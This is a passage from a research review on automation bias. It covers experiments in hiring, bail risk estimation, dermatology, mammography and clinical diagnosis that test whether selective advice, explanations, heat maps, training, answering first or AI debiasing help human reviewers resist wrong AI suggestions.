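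In theory, the better AI with silence should have led to the best decisions, since a perfect reasoner using it would have made only one mistake in 25. But participants were inconsistent when they decided alone. Without advice, they would have done best by hiring every sales applicant and no communications applicants, but they seemed to hire from each group about as often as its members were good. Silence helps only if the reviewer's own decision is better than following the advice would have been. Some participants may also have found the silent versions confusing. Of the 961 people who had an AI, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked, and the differences between the versions were clearer among the rest.

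Nobody in this experiment faced blame, and both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so it tests whether the AI adds useful information more than whether it relieves pressure. Designing such an AI for a hospital would be harder, because nobody has a complete table of what doctors know. McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from doctors' past mistakes. The AI would recommend testing a type of patient only if testing would, on average, have done more good than harm to the patients of that type whom doctors left untested. That requires knowing what would have happened to those patients if doctors had tested them.

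### Advising only when it seems likely to help

An AI system can also show its advice only in the cases where it is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant judged 50 defendants. Everyone gave an estimate before seeing any advice, and one group then always saw an algorithm's estimate. For another group, a second program compared the participant's estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only if it was likely to be closer to the truth. They had trained this program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

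The program chose when to show advice, and showed it 37% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.622 with this selective advice and 0.578 with constant advice. On a second scale that penalises large errors more heavily, the scores were 0.781 and 0.770. Showing advice at random times did no better than constant advice on the first scale and worse on the second, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments.

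Selective advice also made participants less likely to call defendants high risk. If estimates above 30% count as "high risk", they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% with constant advice, while false alarms fell from 38% to 23%. By the signal detection formulas, d′, which measures how well participants distinguished the defendants, rose from 0.51 to 0.71. The value of c, which measures how much evidence they needed before calling someone high risk, rose from 0.05 to 0.39. A court that feared new crimes more than needless detention might therefore prefer constant advice.

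People can also find advice harder to resist when they see it less often. Participants gave the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when advice was selective and 31% when it was constant. Selective advice was more often right, but that can't fully explain the difference, because people who saw advice at random times copied it 68% of the time. Within that group, those who saw less advice followed it more closely. If the program shows advice at the wrong moment, the reviewer may therefore be more likely to follow bad advice.

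Clinicians don't always treat a withheld AI prediction as neutral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians treating patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI scored the chance of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which a patient could have in any combination. For one group, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

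On the conditions that the AI usually got wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their clinical work.

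These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean the AI had predicted the condition was absent. Some may still have read it that way, especially when the AI gave another condition a high score. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the worse error for these patients. The researchers knew the right diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. An AI in real use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would hide less bad advice or more good advice.

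### Judging the case before seeing the AI

A reviewer who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice has something to compare it with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found that those who judged first were less swayed by misleading advice. But judging first can also make people resist good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which people who made a provisional decision first accepted fewer AI recommendations, whether right or wrong.

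The clearest clinical comparison is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 US physicians. They worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

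Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). Both scores were higher than the 75% that the physicians who answered first had scored before they saw the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher than the other group (p = 0.026).

The trial mainly shows the disadvantage of answering first when the AI is good. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, and the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so sticking to a first answer was more likely to hurt a physician's score than to help it. Among those who answered first, consulting the AI improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial can't show whether answering first would have protected physicians from a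 worse AI.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also take longer. Physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's advice first, though this difference could be due to chance. Even a short delay could matter in an emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. A hospital might still accept the delay for its legal benefit, since mock jurors blamed a radiologist less for missing a finding when the scan had been read twice.

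Having reviewers give their own answer first doesn't keep them independent for long if they always see the AI's answer afterwards. In Noti and Chen's study, the algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero. Participants without advice did so 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates on average. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate afterwards almost stopped giving zero in their own first estimates, while those who saw it only for some defendants still gave zero 11% of the time.

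Breast screening programmes that have two radiologists read each mammogram usually keep the two readings independent, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. If an AI takes over the first reading, a programme could keep the second one independent by hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist has finished.

When the AI is a language model, the physician's first answer can influence the AI's answer, and the physician could easily mistake the resulting agreement for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their answers into the system along with the case, and told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI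 went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group only 3% of the time.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models were given a clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis, they included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they saw the case alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert notes raised the rate by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from them.

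The models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the misleading notes. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure also recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes, while keeping the benefit of expert notes. A simpler safeguard is to have the model answer from the patient's record before it sees the physician's opinion.

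## Do explanations, training and enforced reflection help reviewers resist a wrong suggestion?

Reviewers might also learn to judge AI advice better even if the AI's suggestions stay the same. Explanations are a popular way to attempt this, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Seeing the reasoning behind a suggestion should help a reviewer notice that it is wrong, but only if wrong suggestions come with visibly worse reasoning than right ones.

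### Explanations written by a language model

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 257 medical students at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 short cases and divided 100 points among five drugs, according to how likely each was to be the right one. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and could divide the points again. About half the students also saw the model's reasoning.

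Each time students divided the points among the drugs, they earned 2 − Σ(p − x)² yuan, where p is the share of points on a drug and x is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. Students could expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. Better answers also raised a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

| Average share of points on the right drug | Recommendation only | With explanation |
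|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations therefore raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. They raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower average accuracy only with an AI that was right less than 44% of the time (4.9/(4.9 + 6.3)).

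The wrong recommendation alone caused much of the shift away from the right drug. Among students who had first favoured the right drug, those then shown only a wrong recommendation left an average of 35.7% of their points on the right drug, compared with 21.3% for those who also saw an explanation. The reported averages imply that students had first favoured the right drug in about a third of the cases the AI got wrong and about 60% of the others. The AI's mistakes were therefore concentrated in cases that students also found hard.

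Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations don't help reviewers notice a wrong answer because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. They measured students' trust in the AI by calculating how accurate it would have to be to justify each change of mind. For example, a student who has no idea which of five drugs is correct gives each one 20 points. If the student knows the AI is right 73% of the time, they should then put 73 points on the drug it recommends. A student who puts 88 points on that drug is treating the AI as 88% accurate.

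By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. The students gave the AI too much weight in both conditions, unlike the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Explanations were least useful to able students who were appropriately unsure of their answers. These students gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a small net loss given how often this AI was right.

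Some students saw probabilities for the AI's two preferred drugs, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lost these students 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful. But students who saw probabilities with an explanation put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, about the same as the 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation. The AI's second choice may sometimes have been the right drug.

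### Laypeople and physicians judging skin images

Explanations may affect experienced doctors differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing more, and others also saw a heat map colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

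The 623 laypeople in the study had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI:

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
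| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same size, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

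The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but they made ambiguous ones sound decisive. When the AI wrongly called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

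The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the disease. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction helped them most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians.

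This is weak evidence of protection, because wrong advice could barely lower the accuracy of physicians who are right about one time in nine, even if they always copied it. A better test would count how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The students were more likely to be right only on images that the AI got right (p = 0.037). This pattern suggests they were copying the AI, but students who ignored the AI would show it too if they found the images that the AI got wrong harder.

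Written explanations helped physicians know when to be confident. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. In a clinic, a physician who recognises their uncertainty can ask a colleague or order a test.

Explanations may also make specialists somewhat more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. Overall accuracy can rise like this even if reviewers do worse on the images that the AI gets wrong.

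### Heat maps on mammograms

The best result for explanations comes from a 2026 study of mammograms led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 exams three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI, the second included an AI's rating on a scale like BI-RADS, and the third added a heat map to the rating. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category.

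When radiologists saw the AI's rating before judging the exam, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without a heat map and 17.8% with one. When they judged the exam first, they abandoned a correct reading for the altered rating in 33.9% of cases without a heat map and 17.2% with one. The least experienced radiologists improved most. Those who saw the rating first followed 41.7% of altered ratings without a heat map and 20.0% with one.

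On the exams with unaltered ratings, radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with the AI and heat maps. They still benefited from good advice, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the heat maps.

The study may overstate how much heat maps protect against wrong suggestions. The heat-map session always came last, so the radiologists had already read every exam twice. The researchers also created the errors by changing the AI's rating, while the heat map may still have reflected its original assessment. A radiologist who saw a "suspicious" rating beside a heat map with no clear focus would have had a clue that something was wrong. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heat map is more likely to match the wrong rating.

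Other results are less encouraging. Heat maps didn't protect the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.3% among radiographers and 9.6% among students, even though participants had heat maps. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised experiment in which explanations didn't fully offset the harm from a biased model.

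### Physicians with AI training

Training might help reviewers spot errors that an explanation makes persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted.

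Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
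|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half of the second group's recommendations, those for three cases, contained errors. If the whole loss came from those cases, the physicians' reasoning scores on them fell by about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

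The course didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. There was also no group without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may have come from good recommendations helping the first group. Physicians shown the wrong recommendations could have scored about as well as they would have without AI.

Other safeguards can also help reviewers who are already trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that accuracy information and a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

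A general course may have the same weakness as a general warning about AI error, because with either one the physician still doesn't know which suggestion is wrong. Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists how AI commonly fails and discussing cases where they disagreed with it. The sepsis review recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice. Unlike a lecture, these methods would at least let reviewers practice rejecting a plausible suggestion.

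### Making reviewers think first

*Cognitive forcing* means using a procedure to interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think. For example, a reviewer might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask to see it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared these three procedures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early online experiment with 199 people. Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the procedures may be less helpful to the reviewers who need them most.

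Later medical studies give less support to the simplest form of enforced reflection, in which reviewers answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each image alone and then with the AI, while others judged it with the AI and then again with the AI's answer hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy among laypeople or physicians.

Seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make some people more dependent on it. Among laypeople, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by an average of 8.4 points, though this wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for having clinicians answer first, but that conclusion is too strong because final accuracy was similar either way.

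Answering first did not reliably protect reviewers in the other studies either. Pesapane's radiologists followed altered ratings about a third of the time even when they had already judged the exam. Khanna and colleagues' students all answered, with money at stake, before they saw the AI's recommendation, and many still switched away from the right drug after wrong advice. Reviewers who have already answered may not work out why the AI's answer differs from theirs.

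### Writing down reasons to counter a frame

Reflection could also reduce framing effects. If wording affects which reasons people look for first, as proposed in query theory, writing down reasons on both sides should help balance their search.

In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008), Almashat and colleagues gave undergraduates three medical problems and asked some of the students to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Students who made no list showed a framing effect in two of the three problems, but those who made a list showed none in either of those two.

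Asking people to justify a choice appears less dependable. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), LeBoeuf and Shafir found that thinking more didn't generally make people less susceptible to framing. People can justify a choice with the reasons the wording brought to mind, whereas listing pros and cons makes them look for other reasons. Neither experiment tested clinicians reviewing an AI suggestion, so the benefit for AI-assisted review is a guess.

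A hospital that wants written reasons should ask for them whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the AI's suggestion. Asking for reasons only when reviewers override it, as Kentucky did with its judges, could make them more likely to accept the suggestion.

### Using an AI to correct human biases

An AI could also help people notice biases in their own thinking. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, reports an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to exchange at least one message with it before answering. The fourth group also had to use it, but for this group the researchers had told the AI to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

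The experiment covered four biases, and framing wasn't one of them. The researchers changed a detail that should have made little or no difference and measured how far people's answers moved:

| Bias | Detail that changed | Effect without AI | Effect when people had to use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already spent £300 or £30 on a room when a better one became free | 29 points | 16 points |
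| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's last trip by the more reliable route had gone badly or well | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether a question about daily births in the US first mentioned 50,000 or 100 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect | Whether a list of magazine subscriptions included a clearly inferior option | No increase in choices of the expensive subscription | The inferior option made people more likely to choose the expensive subscription |

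Outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result, is the most relevant of these to reviewers. The bail judges who detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about a violent crime made a similar mistake.

The AI may have reduced these effects by supplying good answers rather than by improving people's reasoning. A language model can give the approximate number of babies born in the US each day. In the sunk-cost problem, the AI recommended the better room. In the decoy problem, it correctly warned that the inferior option pushes people towards the expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. People therefore need to judge this kind of help as carefully as any other AI advice.

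An AI that encouraged reflection did less to reduce bias than one that gave direct answers. The reflective AI didn't significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, and outcome bias was significantly smaller in the group that got direct answers. Reflection did make people more consistent across two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, but only when they saw the dilemmas in one of the two orders.

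BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone new problems about sunk costs and decoys. The groups showed no significant differences, so people hadn't learned to avoid these biases on their own. Uneven dropout also makes the earlier differences less certain than the sample size suggests. About 94% of the group without AI finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary AI and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice.

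An AI might not help much against framing in particular, because the advice from the models in FrameBench-HPS also often changed with the wording.

### How the remedies compare

Some of these studies compared a remedy with plain AI advice and others with no AI, so comparing their effect sizes doesn't show which remedies work better.

| Remedy | Who was tested | Effect with wrong advice | Effect with right advice |
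|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation added to a drug recommendation | 257 medical students | 4.9 points less accurate | 6.3 points more accurate |
| Written explanation added to a skin diagnosis | Laypeople, from a sample of 623 | 6.5 points less accurate than with the prediction alone | 4.8 points more accurate than with the prediction alone |
| Written explanation added to a skin diagnosis | Primary care physicians, from a sample of 153 | No clear effect, but few right answers to lose | Smaller gain than from the prediction alone across all images, possibly by chance |
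| Heat map added to a mammogram rating | 6 breast radiologists | Gave in to 17.5% of altered ratings, down from 35.0% | 90.1% accurate, compared with 86.2% without AI |
| 20-hour AI course | 44 physicians, all trained | Scored 14 points lower than trained physicians with right advice | Benefit of training unknown, as there was no untrained group |
| Answering before seeing the AI | 623 laypeople and 153 physicians | Possibly less dependence on the AI | No clear difference in final accuracy across all images |
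| Listing pros and cons | Undergraduates | Not tested with AI; removed the framing effect in two problems | Not tested with AI |
| AI as a debiasing aid | 3,793 UK and US adults in four groups | Larger decoy effect after muddled advice | Smaller sunk-cost, outcome and anchoring effects |
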